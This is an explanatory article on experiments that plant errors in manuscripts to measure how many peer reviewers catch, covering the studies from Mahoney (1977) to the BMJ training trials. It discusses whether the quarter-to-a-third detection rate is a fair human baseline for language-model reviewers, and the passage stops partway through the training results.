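# How many planted errors peer reviewers find, and what the figure says about AI reviewers

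## How an experiment with planted errors works

In peer review, outside experts read a scientific manuscript before a journal decides whether to publish it. Part of their job is to catch mistakes, and since the 1970s researchers, mostly at medical journals, have tried to measure how well they do it. The researchers plant mistakes in a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers mention in their reports. Reviewers usually mention about a quarter to a third of them. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested reviewers at the BMJ, a British general medical journal, with three manuscripts that each contained nine serious errors. Reviewers mentioned an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three manuscripts.

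More recently, people who test language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have used this figure as the human score for a model to beat. Whether the figure is suitable for this depends on what the experimenters counted.

### What journals ask of a reviewer

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) defines peer review as the critical assessment of manuscripts by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. In *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the committee acknowledges that people still debate the value of peer review, but says that reviews help editors decide which manuscripts suit their journals.

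The reviewer reads the manuscript, writes a report and recommends that the journal accept the paper, ask for revisions or reject it. The editor makes the final decision, which Emerald Publishing's *The critical role of reviewers* leaves to the editor alone and the Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* lists among the editor's duties.

Peer reviewers don't have to list every fault in a paper. One journal's *Reviewer Guidelines* call for subject knowledge, good judgement and a fair assessment of the work's strengths and weaknesses, and a reviewer can provide all of these while leaving out half the mistakes. A reviewer who identifies two fatal problems and recommends rejection has told the editor what they need to know.

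*Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey by the charity Sense about Science in which 56% of reviewers complained of a lack of guidance and 68% thought formal training would help. In the BMJ's trial of reviewer training, a review took a little under two hours on average, according to the figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

### The missing denominator

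If a reviewer's report points out four flaws in a paper, the editor cannot tell whether the reviewer found four out of four or four out of twelve, because nobody has a full list. If a second reviewer finds three more, the editor learns that the first one missed something, but there may still be flaws that neither reviewer found.

Natural errors, the ones researchers make in their own papers, are difficult to count. Omissions are a partial exception, because a reader can go through a paper and list what it leaves out. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials (studies that assign patients to treatments by chance). Wrong analyses and unfair comparisons are harder to list.

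Another approach is to collect papers in which errors have since been found. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or a retraction, and its compilers checked the errors with the papers' authors and with human annotators. Lists of this kind are unreliable without such checks. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out that the notes on withdrawn papers often fail to specify the error, and that a withdrawn preprint that was never peer reviewed may well contain other errors. Comments on PubPeer, a website where readers flag problems in published papers, can be based on a misreading.

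Even a perfectly checked list of errors is incomplete, because it contains only errors that somebody noticed. The errors nobody noticed matter most to anyone who wants to know how much reviewers miss.

### Writing the list first

A planted error is a flaw that experimenters deliberately put into a manuscript. They list these errors before any reviewer sees the paper, so they know the total and can calculate what share of them reviewers find.

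Researchers first prepare a test manuscript to send to reviewers, either by inventing a paper or by altering a published one. Inventing a paper takes more effort but leaves no original for anyone to find. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took published papers, removed the authors' names and changed the titles, but some reviewers still found the originals through literature searches. A few of those reviewers concluded that the paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. A language model may also have been trained on the original paper, which is why Xi and colleagues picked only recent papers for their test.

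The next step is to write the errors. Each must be clear enough that a fair reader would agree it is wrong, and noticeable from the manuscript itself, but it should not be absurd. For *SciReview*, a test of language models, a domain expert plants a small set of plausible errors in an expert-written text and explains why each is wrong. The rules exclude mistakes that a reader could settle by looking something up. Xi and colleagues instead had language models rewrite passages so that one of a paper's main claims no longer held, and then filtered out trivial edits.

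The researchers who plant the errors also determine how hard they are to find. The same reviewers would find a larger share of obvious errors than of subtle ones. A detection rate therefore applies only to the set of errors used, and nobody has shown that any such set is representative of the mistakes scientists make.

Next the experimenters label each error major if it undermines the study's validity or conclusions, and minor otherwise. These labels are their own, which matters because many published rates count only major errors.

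The manuscript then goes out to reviewers, ideally as any other manuscript would. Some experimenters tell reviewers nothing, while others disclose that the paper is part of a study. Disclosure may lead reviewers to try harder than usual, or less hard because no real publication depends on their review.

When the reports come back, assessors compare each one with the list of planted errors. They have to judge whether vague comments count as hits, such as "the randomisation could be described more clearly" when the planted error is that doctors chose which patients got the treatment. To guard against misjudgements, two people usually score every report independently. In the 2004 BMJ trial, the two assessors did not know who had written a report or which training the reviewer had received. Their counts agreed well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

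If a manuscript contains *n* planted errors and a reviewer mentions *d* of them, that reviewer's share is *d*/*n*. The detection rate is the average of these shares over all the reviewers.

### A small example

For example, experimenters might plant nine major errors in the report of an invented trial of text-message reminders for hospital appointments, then send the report to three reviewers.

| Planted error | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
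|---|---|---|---|
| Reception staff chose which patients got messages | mentions | mentions | mentions |
| The trial had too few patients to show a difference | – | – | mentions |
| Staff who counted missed appointments knew who got messages | – | – | – |
| A fifth of the patients vanish from the analysis | mentions | mentions | – |
| The main outcome changes between methods and results | – | – | – |
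| The analysis treats repeat visits as separate patients | – | – | – |
| Text and table give opposite results | – | – | mentions |
| The two groups differed in age from the start | – | – | – |
| The conclusion recommends messages for every hospital | mentions | – | – |

Reviewer A mentions three of the nine planted errors, so her share is 33%. Her report also makes two points that are not on the list. She notes that the clinics closed for a week in the middle of the trial and that the analysis did not allow for it. She is right, and this is a natural error, a mistake that was in the paper before any were planted. She also complains that a percentage in the results is wrong, but the percentage is correct and she has miscalculated. That complaint is a false positive, a report of a flaw that does not exist.

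Neither point changes her score. She would still have 33% without the good one or with twenty more miscalculations. A reviewer who objected to every sentence in the manuscript, on every conceivable ground, would score 100%, but the review would be useless.

Human reviewers rarely go that far, since long reports take them time. A language model can produce a long list in almost no time, and Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* relays a warning from researchers that AI systems can flag accurate results as errors. One remedy is to cap the number of guesses. Xi and colleagues scored models on their top three and top ten guesses, and the best model, GPT 5, scored 19.2% with three and 39.1% with ten. A cap limits false positives but does not count them. To count them, someone has to check every point in every report that is not on the list of planted errors. A scorer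 who treated all those points as wrong would mark Reviewer A down for noticing the closed clinics, which the experimenters had missed. Xi and colleagues chose papers that had already passed peer review partly to make such cases rarer.

The rate also counts every error on the list equally and does not include the reviewer's recommendation. Reviewer A may well have advised rejection because of the error in the first row alone, and that would have been enough for the editor.

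### One reviewer or several

In the example, Reviewer B mentions two of the nine errors and Reviewer C mentions three. The average share across the three reviewers is 30%, which is the detection rate. But an editor who receives all three reports learns of five different errors, or 56%. This is the panel detection rate, the share of planted errors that at least one of a manuscript's reviewers mentions.

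The share of errors a panel finds can't be calculated from the detection rate alone, because it also depends on how many errors the reviewers find in common. If A and C had found the same three errors and B two of those three, the panel would have found 33%. If no two reviewers had found the same error, the panel would have found 89%. The detection rate is 30% in both cases. Real panels presumably fall somewhere in between, since every reviewer notices a glaring error, while an obscure one may be noticed only by the one reviewer who knows the method.

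The commonly cited figure, a quarter to a third of the planted errors, is the rate for a single reviewer. Journals normally ask more than one person to review a paper, so the share that a panel finds together is closer to what an editor gets.

### Asking for a review, asking for errors

The reviewer's instructions also matter. In an open review, the reviewer is asked for an ordinary report and a recommendation. In a directed search, the reviewer, human or machine, is told to look for errors and list them.

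A letter in Times Higher Education describes an open review from the reviewer's side. The writer had reviewed a BMJ test manuscript with eight planted errors, unaware that it was part of an experiment. He told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three of "a number" of fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if they wanted more for the authors. An assessor checking his report against the list of planted errors could credit him with at most three of the eight, although he had not claimed to list every flaw.

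People who work with language models now often prefer to ask them to look for errors rather than write a full review. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, propose using models to check manuscript quality instead of having them write full reviews as human reviewers do. The instruction can change what a model reports. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah that used 13 papers, each with one planted error. GPT-4 struggled when told to review the paper and did better when told to find errors.

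Researchers can ask reviewers for an ordinary review of a manuscript with planted errors, or tell them to search for errors. Assessors score the reports the same way in both cases, so two percentages from the same manuscript can look comparable even though one measures how many of the errors reviewers chose to mention and the other measures how many they could find when told to search.

### Why testers want a human figure

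A human baseline is a measured human result that testers compare with an AI system's result on the same task. If human reviewers mention 30% of the planted errors in a manuscript and a model mentions 60%, the human baseline is 30%.

The 60% means little without a figure for human experts. It would be a poor score if experts found nearly all the errors and an impressive one if they found a third. Xi and colleagues note that submissions to leading machine learning and AI conferences have grown more than tenfold in a decade while qualified reviewers remain scarce. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that one such conference, AAAI-26, added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. Conference and journal organisers considering the same step would like to know what the AI catches that their reviewers miss.

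Other experiments use different baselines. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged to be unusually good, and asked which were better. That comes closer to what an editor wants, but somebody has to decide what "better" means, and human judgements of reviews have their own biases. Planted errors owe much of their appeal to avoiding much of that argument, because the experimenter checks whether a report mentions each item on a list.

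A baseline most easily goes wrong when the people and the AI models don't do the same task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI test. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) tells researchers to be specific about which human population serves as the reference. Both requests apply to the October 2026 preprint that compared 15 language models with the BMJ's reviewers. Geekweek's article on the preprint, *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, mentions that those reviewers were not told to list every error.

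## The first experiments, 1977 to 1998

The usual detection rates come from four early experiments that were designed to answer other questions. The experimenters wanted to know whether reviewers favour results they agree with, whether a manuscript's language affects its treatment, whether an editor can test reviewers as a teacher tests a class, and whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper. They counted errors to compare one group of reviewers with another, not to measure how many errors reviewers find in general. How hard the errors are to find hardly matters for that comparison, since everyone reads the same ones, but it does matter when somebody quotes the average on its own.

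### Mahoney's typing error

In the 1970s the psychologist Michael Mahoney suspected that reviewers judge a study by whether its results suit them. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports what he believed to be the first controlled experiment on journal reviewing.

Mahoney chose reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* because he could guess their opinions. The journal championed behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for good work in class. Critics were arguing that rewards can backfire, because a child who gets prizes for doing puzzles may lose interest when the prizes stop. Mahoney invented a study in which some preschool children won toys for solving more puzzles, others had the puzzles to play with but got no rewards, and a third group had no access to the puzzles for four weeks. After a six-week break, all the children could play with the puzzles without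 rewards. An associate editor of the journal confirmed that the introduction and methods met its standard.

Mahoney then asked 75 of the journal's guest reviewers to assess the paper, supposedly for a collected volume, and 67 of them (89%) sent a review. He had randomly assigned the reviewers to five versions of the paper, which had the same introduction and methods but differed in the rest. In one version the rewarded children stayed the most interested in the puzzles. Another had the same graph with two labels swapped, so that rewards appeared to do harm. A third had no results. The remaining two had ambiguous results, with a discussion that defended rewards in one and criticised them in the other.

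Reviewers who saw results favourable to rewards rated the methods 4.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who saw unfavourable results rated the same methods 2.4. The first group tended to recommend acceptance after moderate revision, and the second major revision or rejection.

The invented manuscript also contained a typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked rather than planted. The methods section described eight children divided at random into triads, but eight is not divisible by three. The number should have been twelve, and reviewers who received a results section also saw a table with data for twelve children. Mahoney later went back to the reviews to see who had noticed the error.

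Only 3 of the 12 reviewers given favourable results (25%) pointed out the contradiction, against 10 of the 14 given unfavourable results (71.4%). This suggests that people check a paper harder when they dislike what it found, but the groups were small. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it would not have been if a couple of reviewers had responded differently.

The two groups with ambiguous results also do not fit the pattern. Of the reviewers whose version defended rewards, 53.8% noticed the mistake, compared with only 28.6% of those whose version criticised rewards. If dislike of a conclusion made reviewers more careful, the second figure should be higher. Mahoney's ratings are good evidence that results affect how reviewers judge methods, but his typing error is much weaker evidence that results affect what reviewers notice. Later experimenters tested this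 with deliberate errors.

Across all five versions, the percentages imply that 29 of the 67 reviewers, or 43%, noticed the mistake. This figure covers a single arithmetic error, so it can't be compared with an average over eight or ten errors of different kinds.

Mahoney also found that reviewers disagreed far more than they expected to. They predicted that their ratings of the methods would agree at 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual value was 0.03. When he later wrote to them to explain the experiment, 57 answered. Four had been somewhat suspicious, and 13 were unhappy, mostly about the deception.

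### Flaws on purpose

The next experimenters put the flaws in deliberately. *Reviewer Bias* (Ernst, 1992) describes a test much like Mahoney's, with 33 researchers who had published data clearly for or against TENS, a treatment that passes a mild electric current through the skin to relieve pain. They received an invented paper with a positive result, to which Ernst had added both strong points and flaws. The paper had no authors' names, discussion or references, so the researchers had little to judge except the study itself.

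Two years later, Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson (1994) reported a larger experiment from Scandinavia in *Multiple Blinded Reviews of the Same Two Manuscripts*. They asked whether a reviewer's background and the language of the manuscript changed the assessment. They wrote two fictitious papers with deliberate errors and sent them to all the reviewers of a general medical journal. The reviewers missed many of the errors.

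The experiment's main contribution was its design. Nylenna and colleagues gave the same two papers to a pool of reviewers, so they could compare the reviewers with one another. In ordinary peer review, only two or three people read each manuscript, and the next manuscript goes to somebody else. When reports on different manuscripts vary in quality, the editor can't tell whether the difference comes from the reviewers or the papers.

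### An examination for reviewers

Editors' other ways of judging reviewers were rough. At the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, an American journal, editors graded each review from 1 to 5. Michael Callaham and Joseph Waeckerle examined 2,220 of these reviews, by 526 reviewers, for an abstract in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*. Grades for the same reviewer were only modestly consistent, and the editors had no list of what the reviewer had missed.

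Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, tested peer reviewers with a fictitious report in which they had planted 10 major and 13 minor errors. The report described a trial in which intravenous propranolol, a drug normally used for heart conditions, relieved the pain of acute migraine. The trial was supposedly double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting the drug and who was getting a placebo. Baxt and colleagues sent the report to all 262 of the journal's reviewers and received 203 reviews, a response rate of 78%.

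Of these reviewers, 199 made a recommendation, and those who recommended rejection had found the largest share of the errors. The 15 who recommended acceptance had found 17.3% of the major errors and 11.8% of the minor ones. The 67 who asked for revisions had found 29.6% and 22.0%, and the 117 who recommended rejection had found 39.1% and 25.2%. Across all 199, the average detection rate was about 34% for major errors, which the experimenters thought most serious, and 23% for minor ones.

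Finding more errors probably makes reviewers more likely to reject a paper, but the decision to reject may also partly explain why they report more errors. A reviewer who has decided to reject a paper has to justify the decision and so lists more faults, while a reviewer who likes it may leave out a doubt or two. The reports don't show whether reviewers found the errors before or after making their decision.

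More worrying for an editor, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Doctors would act on those conclusions even if they skipped the statistics. Only about 65 reviewers can have noticed this problem, yet 117 recommended rejection, so at least 50 or so must have rejected the paper for other reasons.

Most of the reviewers gave the editor sensible advice. Only 15 of the 199, under 8%, would have accepted the paper as it stood. The reports look poor as a list of errors but fairly good as a vote on whether to publish, though the 67 reviewers who wanted revisions thought that revision could rescue a paper with ten major errors.

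Baxt and colleagues showed that a test manuscript could separate strong reviewers from weak ones, and concluded that it was a workable way to assess reviewers.

### Eight weaknesses at the BMJ

The last of the four experiments dealt with anonymity. At the BMJ, as at most medical journals in the 1990s, reviewers knew who had written a paper, but the authors never learned who had reviewed it. Critics thought this unfair because reviewers might go easy on famous authors, and might write careless reports since nobody would hold them responsible.

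Journals could respond by hiding authors' names from reviewers (blinding) or by making reviewers sign their reports. A trial at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), found some evidence for blinding. Each of 127 manuscripts went to one reviewer who could see the authors' names and one who could not. The blinded reviews scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality and the others 3.1.

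Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, used planted errors to test both remedies. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had accepted but not yet printed, so reviewers could not look up a published original. In *Peer review: some questions from Socrates*, an imaginary conversation between the philosopher and a medical journal editor, Martyn later described these weaknesses as errors of method, analysis and interpretation.

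The altered paper went to 420 reviewers from the journal's database, in five groups chosen at random:

- Group 1 did not see the authors' names and had to sign their reports.
- Group 2 did not see the names and sent unsigned reports.
- Group 3 saw the names and had to sign.
- Group 4 saw the names and sent unsigned reports.
- Group 5 received the paper as the BMJ would normally send it, with the names visible and a request for anonymous comments.

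Reviewers in the first four groups knew that they were taking part in a study. Those in group 5 did not, but their conditions were otherwise the same as group 4's, so the experimenters could check whether people review differently when they know they are being studied.

Reviewers returned 221 reports, a response rate of 53%. On average, they commented on 1.7 of the eight weaknesses in group 1 (21%), 2.1 in group 2 (26%), 1.8 in group 3 (23%) and 1.9 in groups 4 and 5 combined (24%). Neither blinding nor signing helped reviewers find errors. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the largest was less than half an error per report.

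Another BMJ trial from the same period, by van Rooyen, Godlee, Evans and colleagues, also found that blinding made no editorially significant difference to the quality of reviews. It found no apparent Hawthorne effect, a change in people's behaviour when they know they are being studied. This makes it less likely that the detection rate in the planted-error experiment came from reviewers trying harder for the researchers or taking the task less seriously.

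Blinding did affect the recommendations. The odds of recommending rejection were about half as high for blinded reviewers as for those who knew the authors' names, though the uncertainty is large (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 would mean no difference). Still, blinded reviewers seem to have been more favorable to the paper while finding about as many of its errors. In the migraine experiment, the number of errors reviewers found had been related to their recommendations. At the BMJ, something else about the paper, perhaps who its authors were, affected the recommendations but not the number of errors found.

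Overall, reviewers found an average of about two of the eight weaknesses, or 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% of the reviewers, about 35 people, found none. A little under half of the 420 never sent a report, and they might have done better or worse. This matters less to an editor than it would in an opinion poll, since editors also get reports only from people willing to write them.

The four experiments differ enough that their results don't form a series:

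| Experiment | Question | Test manuscript | Errors | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, 1977 | Do reviewers favour results they agree with? | Invented psychology study in five versions | One typing error, not planted | 75 asked, 67 replied (89%) | 25% noticed it with favourable results, 71.4% with unfavourable ones |
| Nylenna and colleagues, 1994 | Do the reviewer's background and the manuscript's language matter? | Two invented papers | Planted errors in both papers | All reviewers of one general medical journal | Reviewers missed many of the errors |
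| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | Can a test manuscript assess reviewers? | Invented trial of a migraine treatment | 10 major and 13 minor, all planted | 262 asked, 203 replied (78%) | About 34% of major and 23% of minor errors found |
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | Do blinding and signing improve reviews? | Real BMJ paper, altered before it appeared | 8 planted | 420 asked, 221 replied (53%) | About 25% found, with no significant difference between groups |

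The familiar range of a quarter to a third already appears in the last two rows, which come from just two manuscripts, both medical.

### The argument about what it meant

Editors heard the BMJ result before it appeared in print. The Peer Review Congress' *1997 Program and Abstracts* (1997) lists Martyn as presenting it at the third international congress on peer review in Prague on 18 September 1997, in a session on hiding authors' names. Callaham, Waeckerle and Baxt also had a poster there on whether editors' ratings of reviewers matched the reviewers' performance on a standardised test. Fišter (2005), in *At the frontier of biomedical publication*, reports that researchers had published only 146 original articles on peer review by the time of the congress, including 11 randomised controlled trials.

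A week later Richard Smith, the BMJ's editor, interpreted the experiment much more broadly than its design was meant to support. In his editorial *Peer review: reform or revolution?* (Smith, 1997), he wrote that there was good evidence of peer review's deficiencies and poor evidence of its benefits. He suggested that the experiment with the eight errors might be interpreted as showing that peer review "does not work".

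That caution was justified, because the experiment compared reviewers who worked under different conditions, not papers that had been through peer review with papers that had not. Smith himself noted that nobody had run the equivalent of a placebo-controlled trial, for instance by letting editors publish what they liked and leaving readers to sort the good papers from the bad in the letters pages. Without such a comparison, a detection rate of 25% shows that reviewers miss a lot, but not that a journal would do as well without them.

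The experiment also tested only the reviewers' reports, while the BMJ made further checks after review. Smith described the journal's procedure in a later book chapter, reprinted as *Peer Review: A Flawed Process at the Heart of Science and Journals* (2020). Editors rejected two thirds of submissions without asking an outside reviewer. If a paper passed review and the editors' weekly meeting, it went to a committee that included practising doctors and a statistician, all of whom were supposed to read every word. The committee might have caught some of the eight errors.

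The BMJ, however, usually asked only one outside reviewer per paper, while most journals asked at least two, so the detection rate for a single reviewer was close to what the BMJ's editors got from peer review. The editor in Martyn's dialogue admits that journal staff usually lack the specialised knowledge to detect technical faults in methods or statistics.

Martyn partly blamed the journals for the poor result. In his dialogue, Socrates gets the editor to concede that reviewing is difficult and that hardly anyone is trained for it, then points out that the journal went to the trouble of proving that untrained people do a difficult job badly. The editor replies that scrutiny continues after publication, because the journal has about 100,000 subscribers and readers write in when it prints a flawed paper. Their letters are a safeguard against some errors, but they come after doctors have read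 the paper, and nobody in the dialogue has counted how many errors they catch.

A sharper reply came much later, after Smith had dropped his earlier caution in an opinion piece for *Times Higher Education* headlined "Why peer review simply doesn't work". He also gave the number of reviewers as 300, but the published paper has 420. *Times Higher Education* printed letters in response, including one by Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford. She had written the review that named three fatal flaws and offered more on request. She had not known about the experiment, so she was presumably in group 5.

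Greenhalgh argued that reviewing is a matter of interpretation and judgement, but that the BMJ treated it as a technical job of spotting errors. She was sure that many reviewers would, like her, dismiss the paper in a paragraph and go back to work.

Stopping after a fatal flaw explains some low scores better than others. A reviewer who does this has still named one flaw, so the 16% who mentioned none of the eight weaknesses can't all have stopped for this reason, unless the flaws they objected to weren't on the experimenters' list. In the migraine experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others, although they had the best reason to stop early. They may still have done so, after four major errors instead of seven or eight. Finding out would require asking reviewers what else they had seen, and the BMJ never took up Greenhalgh's offer.

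In his chapter, Smith moves somewhat closer to her position. He writes that whether peer review works depends on what it is for. If its purpose is to detect errors, the BMJ's experiments count against it. He thought peer review was more useful for improving papers than for choosing which ones to publish. A count of planted errors provides little evidence about how much review improves papers, because no one revises a test manuscript after it is reviewed.

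Blinding lost most of its appeal at the BMJ because the new trials had failed to reproduce the benefit found in 1990. Signing had not helped reviewers find errors either, but it had done no detectable harm, so the journal could base its decision about signing on fairness. In January 1999, *Opening up BMJ peer review* (Smith, 1999) announced that the journal would tell authors who had reviewed their papers, and justified the change with both evidence and an ethical argument.

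The detection rate remained low. Martyn's Socrates had suggested training reviewers, and the BMJ later tested this in a trial by Schroter and colleagues that used planted errors.

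## The BMJ trial of reviewer training, 2004 and 2008

The BMJ's researchers ran a randomised trial of reviewer training because they had found no earlier one. It ran from February 2001 to August 2002, according to its entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Randomised controlled trial of the effects of training peer reviewers* (2004). The National Health Service paid for it. In 2004 Schroter and colleagues reported how training affected the reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues returned to the same reviews to see which errors the reviewers had caught and missed.

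A journal can't send its reviewers away for a year of training, so the researchers tested only training that was short or could be done at home. They wanted to know whether it improved reviews, whether a workshop worked better than a mailed package, and whether any benefit lasted at least six months.

### The reviewers and their training

The researchers assessed 1,256 of the journal's reviewers, of whom 609 (48%) were eligible and agreed to take part. The total in the 2008 paper is 607. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training.

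The researchers also balanced the three groups on age, current involvement in medical research, postgraduate training in epidemiology or statistics, and membership of a journal's editorial board, all of which affect how well people review. Otherwise, most of the statisticians might have ended up in one group by chance, and that group might have found more errors regardless of training.

The full-day workshop covered what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial critically, which means checking step by step whether the methods justify the conclusions. Several of the journal's editors, including Smith and Godlee, helped run it with a team from the Critical Appraisal Skills Programme. Participants took home written instructions and a CD-ROM of further exercises. The self-taught group received a package made from the same materials and a questionnaire about which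 exercises they had done.

All the reviewers reviewed a first manuscript before any training. They received the second two to three months after the training and the third about six months after that. Reviewers received each new manuscript only if they had returned a report on the previous one.

### The three manuscripts

Nick Black, a professor of health services research, created the test manuscripts by altering three published reports of randomised trials, with the original authors' permission. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, such as record-keeping or communication, rather than drugs or operations. A surgeon and a family doctor could both judge such a trial, so unfamiliarity with the medicine is unlikely to explain why reviewers missed errors.

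Choosing a topic relevant to every doctor probably meant that few of the reviewers were specialists in it, so most would have known less about earlier research than a specialist does. An ordinary submission to a medical journal, by contrast, may well go to someone who has worked on the same question for years.

Black put nine major and five minor methodological errors into each manuscript. The researchers published the manuscripts and descriptions of the errors on the BMJ's website, which let others reuse the test later, including on language models.

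The researchers thought the altered papers were so poor that rejection was the most appropriate recommendation, and they acknowledged that the BMJ would not usually send its reviewers papers this bad. A reviewer of a typical submission might have to find one or two serious problems in a mostly competent paper. Each altered paper had nine, and any two or three of them were enough to justify rejecting it.

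### What the reviewers were told

Reviewers received the manuscripts in much the same form as any other paper from the BMJ. They had three weeks and the journal's standard guidance, and they were not paid. But the researchers told them that the papers were part of the study.

Schroter and colleagues do not mention telling the reviewers that the papers contained deliberate errors. They describe some reviewers who came across the published originals and realised that somebody had corrupted the text, which they would already have known if they had been told. So the reviewers probably knew that researchers were studying their work but not that there were planted errors to find.

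Nobody asked the reviewers for a list of errors either. They were doing an open review, but the trained groups had recently spent a day, or several evenings with a CD-ROM, learning how to find fault with randomised trials. The same people then sent them a randomised trial to review, so many must have guessed what to look for. The trained groups' results fall somewhere between what reviewers do unprompted and what they might do if told to search for errors.

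### How many errors they found

Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of the three manuscripts, or 29%, 30% and 33%. These rates are close to those in the two 1998 experiments, although the manuscripts, errors and most conditions were different.

Reviewers varied a great deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first manuscript. Since the average was 2.58, it was not unusual for a report to name one major error or four.

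According to the same article, each manuscript had between 418 and 522 reviewers. Nobody could skip a manuscript and rejoin later, so the first must have had 522 reviewers and the third 418, or about 86% and 69% of the 607.

Everybody was untrained when they reviewed the first manuscript, but many of those who reviewed the other two had done the training, which raised their scores. Because the overall averages include these trained reviewers, the table separates the groups to give a figure for ordinary reviewers. The share of the nine major errors is in brackets.

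| Reviewers | First manuscript (before training) | Second manuscript | Third manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.58 (29%) | 2.71 (30%) | 3.0 (33%) |
| No training | about the same as everyone | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Workshop | about the same as everyone | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Self-taught package | about the same as everyone | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Untrained reviewers found 29%, 24% and 30% of the planted errors in the three manuscripts, an average of a little over 27%, compared with almost 31% for all reviewers. The difference is small, but some of "the BMJ's reviewers" to whom a language model might be compared on the second or third manuscript had just had a lesson in appraising trials.

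Later writers tend to simplify the result. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes all three altered trials, then gives the number of reviewers as 607 and the mean as 2.6 errors. But that mean is for the first manuscript only, and some of the 607 did not review it.

The 2004 paper reports only the major errors because including the minor ones in the totals did not change the comparison between the groups.

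### The error they caught most often

In all three manuscripts, reviewers mentioned biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial relies on chance to make the groups alike at the start. If someone can influence which patients go into which group, the groups may differ from the beginning, and a difference at the end no longer shows that the treatment worked. No later analysis can reliably fix this.

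Schroter and colleagues found that more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had mentioned the biased randomisation. For each manuscript, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it. These reviewers also found fewer errors in total, as did their counterparts in the migraine experiment.

The gap of more than 20 percentage points suggests that this error led to many of the rejections. But up to four in ten of the reviewers who recommended rejection didn't mention the randomisation, so they must have had other reasons. Some reviewers who did notice the error thought the paper could still be published, perhaps because they mistook a flaw in the method for a flaw in its description.

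Reviewers probably caught this error most often because they knew to look for it. How a trial assigned its patients is the first thing people learn to check, and the answer is usually in a sentence or two of the methods section. The guide to reviewing randomised trials offers less experienced reviewers a mnemonic, RAMbo, in which R stands for "randomised". Under R, reviewers ask whether the allocation was random, whether the researchers concealed it and whether the groups were similar at the outset. A reviewer who follows the list checks randomisation first, before tiring or running out of time.

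Biased randomisation also raises the average. If half of all reviewers mentioned it in the first manuscript, for example, reviewers overall found the other eight major errors only about 26% of the time.

Errors in the study's context, meaning the reason for doing it and its relation to what people already knew, were at the other end. Schroter and colleagues warned editors in particular not to count on reviewers to detect these. A reader can see from the manuscript alone that staff chose which patients got the treatment. But to see that a study was unnecessary, or that its introduction gives a lopsided account of earlier work, the reader has to know that work or look it up. The general topics of the three trials may have made these errors harder to detect, because few of the reviewers can have known the literature on medical records well.

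An editor might have expected reviewers to be better at judging the context than at checking the randomisation. An editor or staff statistician can check the randomisation, but judging the context takes knowledge of the field, and journals ask outside experts to review in large part because they have it. If reviewers mostly catch the errors that a checklist would catch, they add less to the journal's own checks than the detection rate seems to suggest. The BMJ's three manuscripts can't settle this, because their reviewers weren't chosen for their knowledge of the topic.

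### What training added

On the second manuscript, the self-taught group found an average of 1.00 more major errors than the untrained group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and the workshop group found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). These are gains of 11 and 9 percentage points in the share of major errors found, and they remained after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how many errors each reviewer had found before training.

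The gain looks less impressive next to the results from the first manuscript, in which every group found roughly 2.6 errors before training. In the second manuscript, the trained reviewers found about three, while the untrained ones found 2.13. So around half of the gap came from the trained groups doing better and half from the untrained group doing worse. The second manuscript was probably harder, in which case the training helped more than the trained groups' improvement suggests. But the untrained reviewers knew they had missed out on the training and may have put less effort into an unpaid review, which would also explain their lower score.

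The quality of the reviews changed even less. Two editors independently rated each review from 1 to 5 using the Review Quality Instrument, an eight-item questionnaire that covers how well the reviewer discusses the methods and whether the comments are constructive and backed up with reasons. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 points, a tenth of the possible range, would matter to an editor.

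On the second manuscript, the self-taught group scored 2.85, the workshop group 2.72 and the untrained group 2.56. The self-taught group's lead of 0.29 over the untrained group was statistically significant but too small to matter by the researchers' own standard. The workshop group's lead was 0.16.
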